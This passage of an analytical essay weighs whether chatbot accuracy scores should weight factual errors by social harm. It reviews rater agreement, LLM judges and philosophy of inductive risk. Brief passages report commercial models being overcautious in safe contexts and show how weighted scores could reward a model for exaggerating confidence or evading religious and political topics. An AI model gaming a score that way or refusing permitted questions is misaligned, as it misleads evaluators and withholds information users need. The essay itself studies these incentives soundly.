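Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If Ana and Ben had each called 50 errors critical and again agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.76. On a common scale from Landis and Koch, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair, up to 0.60 moderate and up to 0.80 substantial.

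Ana and Ben each report ten critical errors, but only four are on both lists, so their labels could rank two chatbots differently.

Raw agreement and kappa often differ. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares the verdicts of several language models. On safety, Gemma's verdicts matched the others' 84.6% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.02 because chance alone would have produced about 84.3% agreement. On a cultural criterion, kappa was 0.02 for GPT and 0.14 for Gemini. In another comparison, most models had kappas of around 0.9 on whether an answer was a refusal, which is much easier to judge.

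### Critical errors in translation

The most direct tests of whether people can pick out the worst errors come from translation research. For a 2021 competition at WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, three professional translators checked each of 10,000 translations from English for critical errors. Agreement was low, according to Al Sharou and Specia, and it was unclear whether the translators had misunderstood the task or the task was hard.

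Al Sharou and Specia then ran a smaller study with closer supervision. They used the competition's five categories of critical error and added one for instructions and one for anything else. The examples come from their data, with the translations put back into English.

| Category | Original | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | You're killing the planet (with an expletive) | May the damn planet kill you |
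| Health and safety | Teenagers suffer from GERD (acid reflux disease) | Teenagers suffer from "root disease" |
| Names | Rocky | rock |
| Sentiment or negation | Restaurants that do not serve pork | Restaurants that serve pork |
| Numbers, dates and units | Two and a half times the limit | Double the limit |
| Instructions | Can anyone help? | Can I help you? |
| Other | Admins, beware of him | Admin is aware of him |

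Some of these errors hardly seem catastrophic, and how bad others are depends on the reader, which the categories don't account for. The restaurants were in Singapore and Indonesia, so the lost negation could matter to a Muslim looking for somewhere to eat but to few other people.

For each of three target languages, three translators labelled translations of 100 sentences from Wikipedia users' comments. They decided whether each translation contained a critical error and, if so, categorised the first one.

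| Target language | Kappa: critical or not | Kappa: category |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Italian | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Arabic | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The translators agreed fairly well that something was badly wrong, but less well on what was wrong. For example, two of the Chinese raters treated sentences that looked like commands as instructions, which the other raters seldom did. This kind of disagreement would change the score if evaluators gave each category its own weight.

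The higher figures probably overstate agreement. Al Sharou and Specia chose half the sentences for features that confuse translation systems, such as insults and misspellings, and the other half for lacking them. They acknowledge that this may have raised agreement, since clear contrasts are easier to judge than borderline cases. They also suspect that two of the Chinese raters worked together, despite instructions not to. The study also has almost no data on some of the most dangerous errors. In each language, raters applied the health and safety label to fewer than one sentence in 100 on average, and the same was true of numbers and dates. Most critical errors were in the toxicity category.

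In each language, one rater attended a training session, one asked for clarification without attending, and one had only the written guidelines. In Italian and Arabic, the trained rater and the one who asked for clarification agreed best, with kappas of 0.91 and 0.84, while every pair that included the third rater scored between 0.64 and 0.70. Al Sharou and Specia take this as evidence that training helps. It may well help, but in Chinese the trained rater agreed best with the one who had only the guidelines. Because each language had only one trained rater, the pattern could also reflect individual skill or effort. The raters were volunteers who spent between two and eight hours on the work.

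Their questionnaires suggest more specific improvements. Some raters couldn't bring themselves to ignore minor errors because they correct everything in their usual work. Some read only the translation and missed errors that sounded fluent. Others hesitated to ask questions for fear of seeming unqualified. An evaluator of chatbot answers could reduce all three problems by showing the trusted source beside each claim, having raters mark minor errors separately, and answering their questions during the work.

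### Models as judges

Human raters are slow, so evaluators increasingly use language models. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) tested how well models detect critical errors in English-to-German translations. They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect performance and 0 for guessing.

| Test data | Best score from prompting | Best score after further training |
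|---|---|---|
| WMT 2021 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| WMT 2022 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Partly synthetic set, 2025 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

In discussing these results, Chopra and colleagues give the score of their best trained model, GPT-4o-mini, as 0.92 to 0.94, omitting its 0.51 on the 2021 data, where human translators had trouble agreeing. The jump from 2021 to 2022 does not show that the same task became easier. The WMT organisers warn that the 2022 texts came from a completely different domain and had different annotations, and Chopra and colleagues describe the errors in the 2021 set as subtler.

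A model can't match human labels well if the labelers would have disagreed with each other, so the labels may account for some of the shortfall on the 2021 data. The models are also at least a year old. Still, high scores on clear-cut errors are a poor guide to performance on borderline ones, and errors whose severity depends on the setting will often be borderline.

Detecting a critical error requires only a yes-or-no judgement. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also rank errors by severity as people do. They wrote correct Chinese captions for pictures of people, then changed one character in each so that it misstated the person's gender or age, or the colour or type of their clothing. For a man in a yellow shirt, the changed caption might describe a woman, a boy, a purple shirt or a yellow coat. Four models,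 and 25 students in a laboratory, rated the quality of the captions from 0 to 100, sometimes given the picture and sometimes only the correct caption.

The students were harshest on gender errors, which scored 26 points lower than age errors on average. Colour errors scored 16 points lower than age errors, and clothing-type errors scored slightly higher. The models also gave gender errors the lowest scores, but GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models rated colour errors about as leniently as age errors, or slightly more so. Only Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, put all four types in the same order as the students. It did so only when working from text, and it separated the types less clearly than the students did.

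Sun and colleagues suggest that the models have absorbed social norms about gender but lack the brain mechanisms that make a wrong colour so striking to people. The experiment does not test this explanation. People's rankings also vary somewhat. In an earlier experiment by van Miltenburg and colleagues, online raters judged colour errors worse than gender errors. Seeing the picture also made the students about six points harsher on errors of colour and clothing type, so severity ratings depend partly on what raters are shown.

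The students rated the quality of captions, not the harm an error could do. They may have marked down a caption that got a tennis player's shirt wrong simply because the mistake was obvious, even though it harms nobody. A news summary that gets someone's religion wrong can do harm, but most readers would not notice the error. A model that ranked captions exactly as the students did could therefore still be bad at judging which errors are dangerous.

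Studies of health and counselling come closer to testing judgements of harm. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which models agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Kappa can be weaker than the percentage suggests. One study had 80% agreement but a kappa of 0.59. Agreement can also depend on the material. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 for unaltered concepts but only 0.24 for altered ones.

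*MHSafeEval* (2026) compares a model's severity scores for 100 counselling dialogues with the judgments of two human annotators. Agreement on whether a dialogue was harmful was between 78% and 87%, which the paper calls strong, but kappa was between 0.33 and 0.39, which is fair on Landis and Koch's scale. The comparison counts every severity score from 2 to 5 as harmful, so it doesn't test whether the model can tell a 3 from a 5, as a weighted score would require. Model judges agreed poorly in Wang's ERRORQUAKE, where they had to use a fine scale.

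### Who the raters are

Raters can also disagree because they know different things. *Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied posts that religious and ethnic minorities in Bangladesh consider insensitive. In one, a member of the Bengali majority told people who wanted the army out of "the hills" that they didn't know how little they knew. GPT-4 classified the post as neither hateful, hurtful nor culturally insensitive.

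A man from an ethnic minority who had worked on Indigenous rights rejected that verdict because it ignored what his community had been through. The hills are the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where Indigenous people have faced displacement, settlement on their ancestral land and a heavy military presence. The post contains no slur, and its literal meaning is only that some people are ignorant. A reader has to know about the army's role to see why the post might hurt.

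Das and colleagues had collected 132 such posts from 22 members of the Hindu and Chakma communities, who also explained their objections. When GPT-4 could look up these explanations, it called the post about the army dismissive and condescending, and the expert preferred that answer. But the test posts came from the same collection, so GPT-4 could have found an explanation of the post it was judging. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 can use such an explanation, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would recognise a new post of the same kind. And because somebody had found every post insensitive, a system that objected to everything would have done well.

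The evidence about raters is just as limited. Two experts, one Chakma and one Hindu, looked at responses to ten posts, so it is unknown whether other readers from their communities would have agreed with them. Another 15 people chose the most useful of five styles of feedback. Their preferences differed significantly by ethnicity (p = 0.01) but not by religion (p = 0.60), though the sample was too small to rule out a religious difference.

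A much larger study finds that people's backgrounds predict little, on average, about how harmful they rate a request. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while liberal, male and more educated raters gave lower ones. Race and the importance of religion did not predict ratings by themselves, although race slightly changed how heavily people weighed harm to children.

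These percentages don't show that raters nearly always agreed. Much of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it presumably came from personal differences the questionnaire didn't capture. Li and colleagues also chose requests ranging from benign to clearly harmful, which makes differences between requests look large relative to differences between people. An average over 150 requests could also hide wide disagreement on the few that concern a rater's own community. The Bangladeshi expert's objection came from knowing the history of a particular place, which "ethnicity" and "importance of religion" measure badly.

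Other studies do find differences by religion. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) cites earlier research by Kumar and colleagues in which religious people were more likely to rate online comments as toxic. In its own analysis, high scores from raters who consider religion important corresponded least to the whole crowd's judgment of severity. These raters may use the scale less precisely, or they may notice offence that the crowd misses. The measure cannot show which, because it uses the crowd's judgment as its standard.

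Severity ratings also depend on whose harm the question asks about. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people rated how harmful AI-generated images were to themselves and to others. They generally rated the harm to others higher, and the difference was larger for White raters than for non-White raters. If an evaluator asks only how harmful an error is, each rater has to decide whose harm to consider.

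Training and clearer instructions can reduce disagreement that comes from confusion. When raters disagree because they don't know the setting, the remedy is to use raters who do, or at least to give the existing raters a written account of it. When raters disagree about values, training mostly teaches them to apply the trainer's values, so a rise in kappa would be misleading.

Majority votes can similarly override a minority's judgment. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, about 41% of random five-person panels will include at least one of its members, and they will hold a majority on fewer than 1%. For errors about a particular group, an evaluator could reserve places on the panel for its members and publish each group's average alongside the overall average. If both communities in the town rate the false sentence about the temple as severe, the evaluator can use a large weight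 with some confidence. If only the accused community does, the evaluator still has to decide whose judgment to use, but readers can see that the communities disagreed.

### Unknown readers

Raters may agree perfectly and still misjudge severity because they all have the wrong reader in mind. Kempermann and colleagues found that a model judge with no information about the user rates advice as if the user were average, which suited some users better than others. For moderately vulnerable people, giving the judge a user profile left the safety ratings of financial advice roughly unchanged but lowered those of health advice by about one point on a seven-point scale.

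If an evaluator can estimate who the readers are, the harm can be averaged over them:

$$\bar H(c) = \sum_r P(r)\,H(c, r)$$

Here $P(r)$ is the share of readers of type $r$, and $H(c, r)$ is the expected harm if such a reader receives the false claim $c$. In the temple example, the expected harm was 2.5 for the resident and 0.0088 for the student. If one reader in 1,000 is like the resident and the rest are like the student, the average expected harm is 0.011. If one in ten is like the resident, the average is 0.26, about 23 times as high. The evaluator may have no idea which share is right, and recruiting more raters will not help them find out.

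Usage data would help estimate how common each kind of reader is. The company behind a chatbot could count how many questions about the town came from the surrounding region, in which languages and in which weeks, and share the totals without revealing anyone's conversations. Evaluators outside the company could instead publish a separate score for each kind of reader. They still wouldn't know how common each kind is, but they would avoid combining the scores using an unstated guess.

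A rater, whether a person or a model, has to use the context it is given, and people do. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 queries that sound harmful with a description of one context that makes it safe and one that makes it unsafe. The context had a large effect on human raters' judgments. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, and seven models matched the majority's verdict between 78% and 89% of the time.

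If the human majority always changed its verdict with the context, a model that ignored the context would give the same verdict on both versions of a query and be right half the time. Scores of 78% to 89% therefore suggest that the models made some use of it. The mismatches were most notable for commercial models in safe contexts, which suggests that they tended to be too cautious there. These models date from 2024, and the study is about whether a system should answer a query, not how bad a false answer would be.

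Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 model judges in two ways, with less encouraging results. They first gave the judges extra facts. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised accuracy (F1 score) by about 10% on 194 English requests that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024. Explaining local terms made no consistent difference for requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most of the models already knew the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm in either case.

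Alloula and colleagues also gave the judges new rules. Under one version of the safety policy, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even neutral information. In the multilingual set, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%. The judges could follow unusual rules in principle, since most made no mistakes when the policy banned only ball sports. They also adapted more than twice as well when asked to sort requests into "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", with the same definitions.

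Telling a model about a riot last week may well improve its judgment, because it is unlikely to know about the riot already. But if it is told to count a false accusation as more severe after a riot, it may appear to follow this new rule while still applying its old idea of severity. An evaluator could instead ask the model factual questions, such as which group the claim blames and whether the description mentions recent violence against that group, and then calculate the weight from a fixed table. Nobody has tested this for factual errors. A simple test would be to give the model both descriptions of the town and see whether its answers change when they should.

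### When raters agree but are wrong

Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) makes this point about a panel of four model judges that assessed whether an AI system had responded appropriately to medical questions lacking important details. On a sample of 50 answers, all four were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. Adding judges did not bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians', and if models share a bias, a larger panel only makes the biased answer look more certain.

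The clinicians are also an imperfect standard. The author agreed with one of them on 47 of the 50 answers, a kappa of 0.88, but the two clinicians' kappa with each other was only 0.47. The author attributes the low figure partly to most answers falling in one category, which can lower kappa. But a measure designed to be less sensitive to this problem was only 0.50, so most of the disagreement seems to be real. A model could therefore look more or less safe depending on which clinician set the standard.

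People can share a mistake too. Ten police officers who could not read Arabic might all have taken the Palestinian worker's "good morning" post for a threat, because they would all have relied on the same mistranslation.

Severity ratings should be checked against what happens after people read the false claim, but no study has compared ratings of factual errors with later harm. The Cunliffe-Jones model, which fact-checkers use to predict harm, has not been tested this way either. Evaluators could start by having raters state probabilities in advance, such as a 2% chance of an attack within a week. Across many claims, these probabilities can be compared with events, whereas a rating of "critical" is hard to prove wrong.

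Checking raters' estimates of rare harms would take a lot of claims. Suppose raters give each of 100 claims a 2% chance of leading to an attack. If they are right, there is a 13% chance that no attack follows any of the claims. If the true chance is 0.2% per claim, that rises to 82%. Seeing no attacks would therefore be only weak evidence that the raters had exaggerated. With 1,000 claims, the expected number of attacks would be about 20 at the higher rate and about 2 at the lower one, a difference that would be much easier to detect.

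Researchers would get results sooner by studying more common outcomes. After an election, they could ask people who had received a wrong deadline whether they voted, and compare them with similar people who had received the right one. Volunteers could also read a true or a false account of the temple fire, say how much they trust each community, and then learn the truth. This would measure belief and some of its effects on attitudes, but not whether anyone would act. If errors that raters consider severe changed attitudes no more than errors they consider minor, there would be little reason to base weights on the ratings, even if the raters agreed closely.

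## Arguments for and against weighting by social harm

An evaluator may accept that the false sentence about the temple is dangerous in one town and harmless in another, yet still keep that danger out of the accuracy score. The argument for including it has five premises:

1. Evaluations guide decisions about which system to build, buy or release.
2. Factual errors differ in their expected harm.
3. Social context accounts for part of the difference.
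4. Evaluators can estimate that part well enough to use it.
5. The estimate belongs inside the accuracy score.

If all five premises are true, an evaluator who counts every error equally will sometimes steer people towards the more harmful of two systems. Someone who rejects only the last premise can still publish a separate figure for harm.

### Whether scores guide decisions

*Beyond Accuracy: Regulating Hallucination Risks in Generative AI in the EU and US* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes accuracy as a main test of language models for both regulators and companies. The UK's data protection authority focused on accuracy when it consulted on generative AI, and its Swedish counterpart presents the legal duty of accuracy as a practical tool against hallucination. OpenAI and Google cite accuracy when they launch models. These examples show that people with power over AI pay attention to accuracy,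 but none shows an accuracy score changing a decision to buy or release a model.

Li, Yi and Chen think accuracy gets too much attention. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which a system that is right more often also seems more authoritative, so people check it less. Under the expected-harm formula, a model that halves its error rate does as much harm as before if readers become twice as likely to believe its false claims. An answer can also mislead by flattering the user or by making one view look like a consensus. Li, Yi and Chen want regulators to pursue other aims alongside accuracy, such as user autonomy, and suggest that models express uncertainty, but they don't propose harm weights. A severity-weighted score could even worsen the paradox, because a good score would suggest that a system is safe as well as accurate.

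Influence also makes a bad score more harmful. If developers train models to do well on it, a badly chosen weight will change what millions of people read.

### Whether weights would change the ranking

Few people would dispute that some errors do more harm than others, or that the setting can make the difference. Israeli police arrested the Palestinian worker over a mistranslated greeting partly because attackers had used bulldozers before. A sceptic can reply that weighting is unnecessary for comparing models if dangerous errors make up the same share of every model's errors. The model with the fewest errors would then also do the least harm, so weighting would add work without changing the ranking.

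In medicine, the ranking of models changes with the kind of harm measured. Nobody has made the same comparison for errors that are dangerous because of religion, ethnicity or politics, so it is plausible but unproven that weighting errors by social harm would change which model ranks first.

### How good the estimates have to be

Raters often disagree about severity, and no study has checked their ratings of factual errors against later harm. But equal weights aren't necessarily safer, because they assume that every error is equally harmful. The reliability of the ratings should therefore affect the size of the weights more than the decision to use them.

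Suppose that 5 of every 100 errors are dangerous and do 25 times as much harm as the rest. Raters recognise 70% of the dangerous errors, but they also label 10% of the ordinary ones dangerous. They will then label 13 errors dangerous on average, of which only 3.5 really are. With the harm of an ordinary error as 1, the average harm is

$$\frac{3.5\times 25 + 9.5\times 1}{13}\approx 7.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.5\times 25 + 85.5\times 1}{87}\approx 1.4$$

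for errors with and without the label. The weights should therefore differ by a factor of about 5, although the true harms differ by a factor of 25. If the labels were no better than chance, the two averages would be equal, and so should the weights be.

To do this calculation with real numbers, an evaluator would need to know how often raters miss dangerous errors, and nobody does. The current evidence might justify modest weights for clear cases, but not the factor of 280 between the student and the resident.

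### Harm and the standard of evidence

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether harm belongs in a judgment of truth. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) points out that no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one is called inductive risk.

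Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds the same risk earlier in research, when scientists record their data. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave female rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and looked for liver tumours. Other pathologists examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the three tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed so much that they decided by majority vote. Calling every borderline slide cancerous may lead to needlessly strict regulation, while calling none cancerous may leave the public exposed. Douglas argues that pathologists should consider which mistake would be worse.

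People who grade chatbots also face borderline cases. Suppose old newspapers report that some residents blamed one community for the temple fire, and a chatbot writes that "the town" blamed that community. A strict grader will mark this as an error, but a lenient one won't. By Douglas's reasoning, the grader should consider the consequences of letting a false accusation pass as true and of penalizing a model for a fair summary.

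This supports letting harm influence a doubtful verdict, which is different from multiplying the verdict by a weight afterwards. An evaluator who does both counts the harm twice. Suppose a grader thinks there is a 20% chance that a claim is false, but marks it as an error because missing a real error could do serious harm. With a weight of 25, the model loses 25 points. If the grader had recorded the probability instead, the expected penalty would have been 0.2 × 25 = 5 points.

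Douglas also limits the role of values. They can help us decide how to treat uncertain evidence, but wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it. Likewise, a claim's harmfulness can't make it false. Severity weights are consistent with this limit as long as they don't penalize true claims.

### One score or a table

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) answers Rudner that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for injecting pet monkeys but not children. A scientist who gives one verdict will serve either the doctor or the vet badly. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve this, because it is too strict for the vet. Jeffrey would have the scientist report a probability and let each of them decide.

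An evaluator who publishes one weighted score is in the position of that scientist. A council in a tense town may think a critical error is as bad as fifty minor ones, while an aviation museum may think it is as bad as three. Of the two assistants compared earlier, the council should choose A, which makes fewer critical errors, and the museum should choose B, which makes fewer errors overall. Both can choose correctly if the evaluator publishes a table of errors by severity.

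*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) defends a similar division of labour without requiring exact probabilities. Scientists can give a range, call a result possible or unlikely, or make it conditional on stated values. The threshold of six minor errors for the two assistants is a conditional finding of this kind, which readers can accept whatever weights they prefer. Betz defends this division partly on democratic grounds, because a society's goals should come from its legitimate institutions and not from a handful of experts.

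Rudner had anticipated part of this reply. He argues that to report a probability of 90% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which still requires a value judgment. Jeffrey responds that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he admits that the objection is one of the strongest against his view. Douglas makes the related point, in a passage that Betz quotes, that anyone who decides the remaining uncertainty is too small to mention has made a moral judgment about the consequences. Betz doubts that a sufficiently cautious claim still carries a substantial risk of error.

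Tables also require judgments, because someone has to decide how many severity classes to use, where to put borderline errors and whether to include a column for the social setting. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers can't avoid value judgments, for practical reasons including the form in which they must communicate results. That seems true of tables, but it doesn't make them as value-laden as a single score. If the evaluator also publishes the individual errors, readers can reclassify the borderline cases and recalculate.

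A table works less well for training, because a developer usually has to turn the results into one number per answer, and so has to choose weights. This is consistent with Jeffrey's argument, because the developer is deciding what to do. The philosopher Isaac Levi similarly distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it, according to *Inductive Risk*. So a company may have good reason to use harm weights in training even if a public evaluator should leave them out of a headline score.

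### Importance and honest confidence

Epistemologists separately disagree about whether a measure of accuracy can give more weight to claims that matter more. *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory* (Levinstein, 2018) is about what is worth knowing rather than social harm, but its result applies to any weights that work the same way.

The starting point is a penalty for misplaced confidence. If someone gives a claim a probability of $c$, and $x$ is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, the penalty is

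$$\lambda\,(c-x)^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the claim's importance. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1 for every claim, the sum of these penalties is the Brier score. A score is proper if people always expect to do best by reporting the probability they really believe. Fixed weights cause no problem. A claim about physics can count ten times as much as one about a sitcom, and the score remains proper.

But a claim's importance often depends on other facts. Levinstein gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who nearly lost his second campaign for the US Senate. If he had lost, the details of his life would hardly have been worth five volumes of biography. Levinstein proves that if the importance of one claim depends on whether another is true, a score can't be proper and also have all three of these standard properties: it adds up over claims, it improves whenever confidence moves towards the truth, and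 it varies smoothly.

Suppose a building has burned down this morning and a model thinks there is a 50% chance of arson. A crowd will gather tonight with a probability of 80% if it was arson and 20% if it was an accident. The evaluator will later weight the answer by 9 if a crowd gathered and by 1 if not. The average weight is then 7.4 if it was arson and 2.6 if it was an accident, and the report with the lowest expected penalty is

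$$c = \frac{0.5\times 7.4}{0.5\times 7.4 + 0.5\times 2.6} = 0.74$$

The model does best by reporting a 74% probability of arson when its estimate is only 50%, a dangerous exaggeration in a tense town. The incentive to exaggerate disappears if the weight depends only on facts available to the model when it answers, such as a riot last week. Evaluators should therefore not weight an answer by the harm that followed it.

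Answers given without probabilities can also go wrong. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a suspect belonging to a minority and 40% to his belonging to the majority. The penalty is 25 points for wrongly naming the minority and 1 point for wrongly naming the majority. If the model has to answer and gets no credit for being right, its expected penalty is 10 points for naming the minority and 0.6 for naming the majority, so it does best by giving the answer with the lower probability.

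Letting the model decline to answer removes this incentive, provided the confidence target is never below 50%. But the model would still have to be 96% sure before naming the minority and only 50% sure before naming the majority, so users would learn the truth about majority suspects sooner. People would reasonably call that biased. Setting a single penalty for the question, whichever group the answer names, avoids this problem.

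### Mixing truth and harm

A model that loses 100 points may have made 100 minor errors, which would make it error-prone, or four critical errors at 25 points each, which could make it dangerous. The total doesn't show which, so readers can't use it to learn how often a model is wrong or how often it endangers people.

Defenders of weighting can reply that any summary loses information, including the plain error rate, which hides the mix of errors completely. That is true, but the error rate means the same thing whoever calculates it. The objection is therefore a sound argument against replacing the error rate with a weighted score, but not against publishing both. Calling the weighted figure a harm score rather than accuracy would also help.

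### The heckler's veto

Weighting errors by expected violence could have an effect similar to a heckler's veto, which in American law occurs when officials silence a speaker because hostile listeners threaten disorder. If a false story would insult two communities equally, but only one has members who riot when insulted, the error about that community would get the larger weight, and the other community would get less protection because its members are peaceful.

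The expected-harm formula treats all violence alike, but who commits the violence matters. In Southport, rioters attacked a mosque after false claims that the suspect was Muslim. Giving that error a large weight protects the people the rioters wanted to hurt, so the rioters gain nothing from it. The veto arises when the group threatening violence is also the group that the weight protects.

An evaluator could exclude violence by people who object to how a claim portrays them, and count only harm to the people the claim puts at risk. This fits the principle that the law should protect people from violence without shielding beliefs from criticism. But it would leave out the deaths of bystanders in riots started by those who object, and these deaths are as serious as any others. An evaluator could report the risk of such violence separately, so that it informs emergency planning without raising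 a group's weight in the score.

The claims are also false, so nobody loses anything when a model stops making them, whereas a heckler who silences a speaker may deprive the public of something true or worth debating. But developers may make the model avoid true statements on the same subject too.

### Small communities

Weighting errors by their total harm favours large groups. Suppose a false rumour does 2 units of harm to each of the 400 members of a small community, or 800 in total. A wrong date for a tax deadline does 0.001 units to each of a million people, or 1,000 in total. The wrong date gets the larger weight, although it barely harms any one person and the rumour seriously hurts 400 people.

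Averaging the harm over the people affected reverses the ranking, but then a rumour that hurts one person counts as much as one that hurts 400 equally badly. A better reply is to classify harms by how serious they are for each victim and add them up only within a class. The rumour then belongs in a higher class than the tax date, and no number of small losses can outrank it. This method also works better for errors about individuals. Li, Yi and Chen mention a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself and was falsely told that he had murdered his children. Under a simple total, the damage to his reputation could count for less than a mildly inconvenient error that reaches millions.

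Weighting errors can't help a group that the test has no questions about. If one question in 1,000 concerns a particular group, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions has a 37% chance of including none about it, so testers have to add such questions deliberately.

### Who controls the weights

Governments that can define harmful falsehood have used that power against their critics. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) notes that authoritarian states used "fake news" laws during the pandemic to stifle opposition. In March 2022, the Russian parliament approved prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "fake" information about the war in Ukraine, meaning information that contradicted the official position.

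A government that controlled only the weights couldn't penalise true statements, because they aren't errors. To do that, it would also have to control the trusted source, which is a good reason for different people to choose the sources and the weights. But a government could still do damage with the weights alone by setting them to zero for falsehoods about a minority it persecutes. Developers would then have no reason to prevent those errors. A minimum weight of 1 for every error would prevent this.

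A democratic majority could also set weights that mostly protect itself. Equal weights don't fully prevent this, because test questions drawn from ordinary use will mostly cover what the majority asks about. Neither system is neutral, but equal weights are harder to manipulate. An evaluator who used other weights would also need to publish the ranking under equal weights, so readers could see what the chosen weights changed.

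### Avoiding religion and politics

William James held that belief has two goals, believing truths and avoiding errors. Horowitz explains in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* that a person who believes nothing achieves the second goal but fails completely at the first. Likewise, a model that never mentions religion makes no errors about it. If such errors carry large weights, a developer can improve the model's score by making it avoid the subject.

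In some settings, models' answers already rarely mention religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark of 150 questions about matters such as forgiveness, marriage and loneliness. None of the questions is directly about religion, but religious people might draw on their faith to answer them. The researchers put each question once to 27 models, and another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, graded the answers. An answer passed if it referred even once to a faith, a practice such as prayer, or clergy such as imams. The average score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion. Grok 4.20 mentioned it noticeably more often than the others.

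1,125 Americans rated how much they would expect religion to come up in answers to a pool of 343 questions. Their average rating was around 3 ("maybe") on a scale from 1 to 5. The models' behaviour correlated only weakly with these expectations (0.257).

The benchmark exaggerates the gap because Wingate and colleagues kept the 150 questions on which people's expectations and the models' answers differed most. They also asked people to imagine a conversation between two ordinary people, and someone who expects a friend to mention prayer may not want a chatbot to. Wingate and colleagues criticise GPT-5.4 for answering a benchmark question about the age of the universe without mentioning creation narratives, but many users would consider its answer of 13.8 billion years complete.

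The grading and the reported pattern are also open to doubt. GPT-5.4 advised a user who regretted past mistakes to consider talking to a "spiritual advisor", yet Wingate and colleagues present this as an answer with no religious content. They conclude that models mention religion more readily when answering abstract questions than in practical situations such as grief. But they list grief among the higher-scoring themes in their results section and among the lowest-scoring in their discussion.

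The benchmark shows that models seldom bring up religion unprompted when answering these questions. It doesn't show whether they refuse to discuss religion when asked, because the researchers left out directly religious questions. It also doesn't test causes, so it can't show that accuracy scores lead models to leave religion out. Wingate and colleagues' suggestion that safety policies and training incentives may favour secular advice is only a hypothesis.

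The objection therefore depends mostly on the incentive to avoid answering, which exists whenever a score counts only errors. The best reply is to give credit for right answers and to penalise refusals when the user needed the information, as medical evaluators do when they count harmful omissions. Developers could also test for avoidance by asking a model the same questions before and after training it on the weighted score, including some explicitly about religion and politics. The weights would have failed if the model became less accurate only because it was more evasive, or made fewer errors only because it answered less. Some refusals are desirable, however, such as declining to state the Southport suspect's religion while there were only rumours.

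### Whose values

Surveys can show how the public weighs harm against other values, but not what the right weights are. Kozyreva and colleagues gave 2,564 Americans hypothetical cases of people who spread falsehoods about the Holocaust, elections, vaccines or climate change. Each respondent decided in 16 cases whether to remove the posts and whether to suspend the account. Most chose to remove the posts on every topic, from 58% for climate change denial to 71% for Holocaust denial.

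| Change in the case | Removing the posts | Suspending the account |
|---|---|---|
| From climate change denial to Holocaust denial | +13 points | +16 points |
| From no harm to severe harm | +9 points | +19 points |
| From a first offence to a repeated one | +4 points | +17 points |

Whether a post was completely false or only misleading made little difference. These respondents cared more about harm than about the size of an error, which supports using harm to set weights. But a post's topic affected removal even more than its stated consequences did, so weights based on such a survey would partly reflect which subjects people find offensive.

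The public is also divided. When forced to choose, 47% of respondents ranked free expression above preventing disinformation. Among Republicans, 64% did so, while 66% of Democrats chose prevention. Republicans were more likely to believe some of the false claims, but Kozyreva and colleagues found that even among respondents with accurate beliefs, Republicans were less willing to act than Democrats. This suggests that the disagreement is partly about values.

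The two sides also disagree about how audience size should matter. Respondents who put preventing disinformation first were more likely to remove posts from accounts with many followers, while those who put free expression first were less likely to. In the expected-harm formula, a larger audience always increases the risk, but nearly half of these respondents may see it as a reason to protect the speaker.

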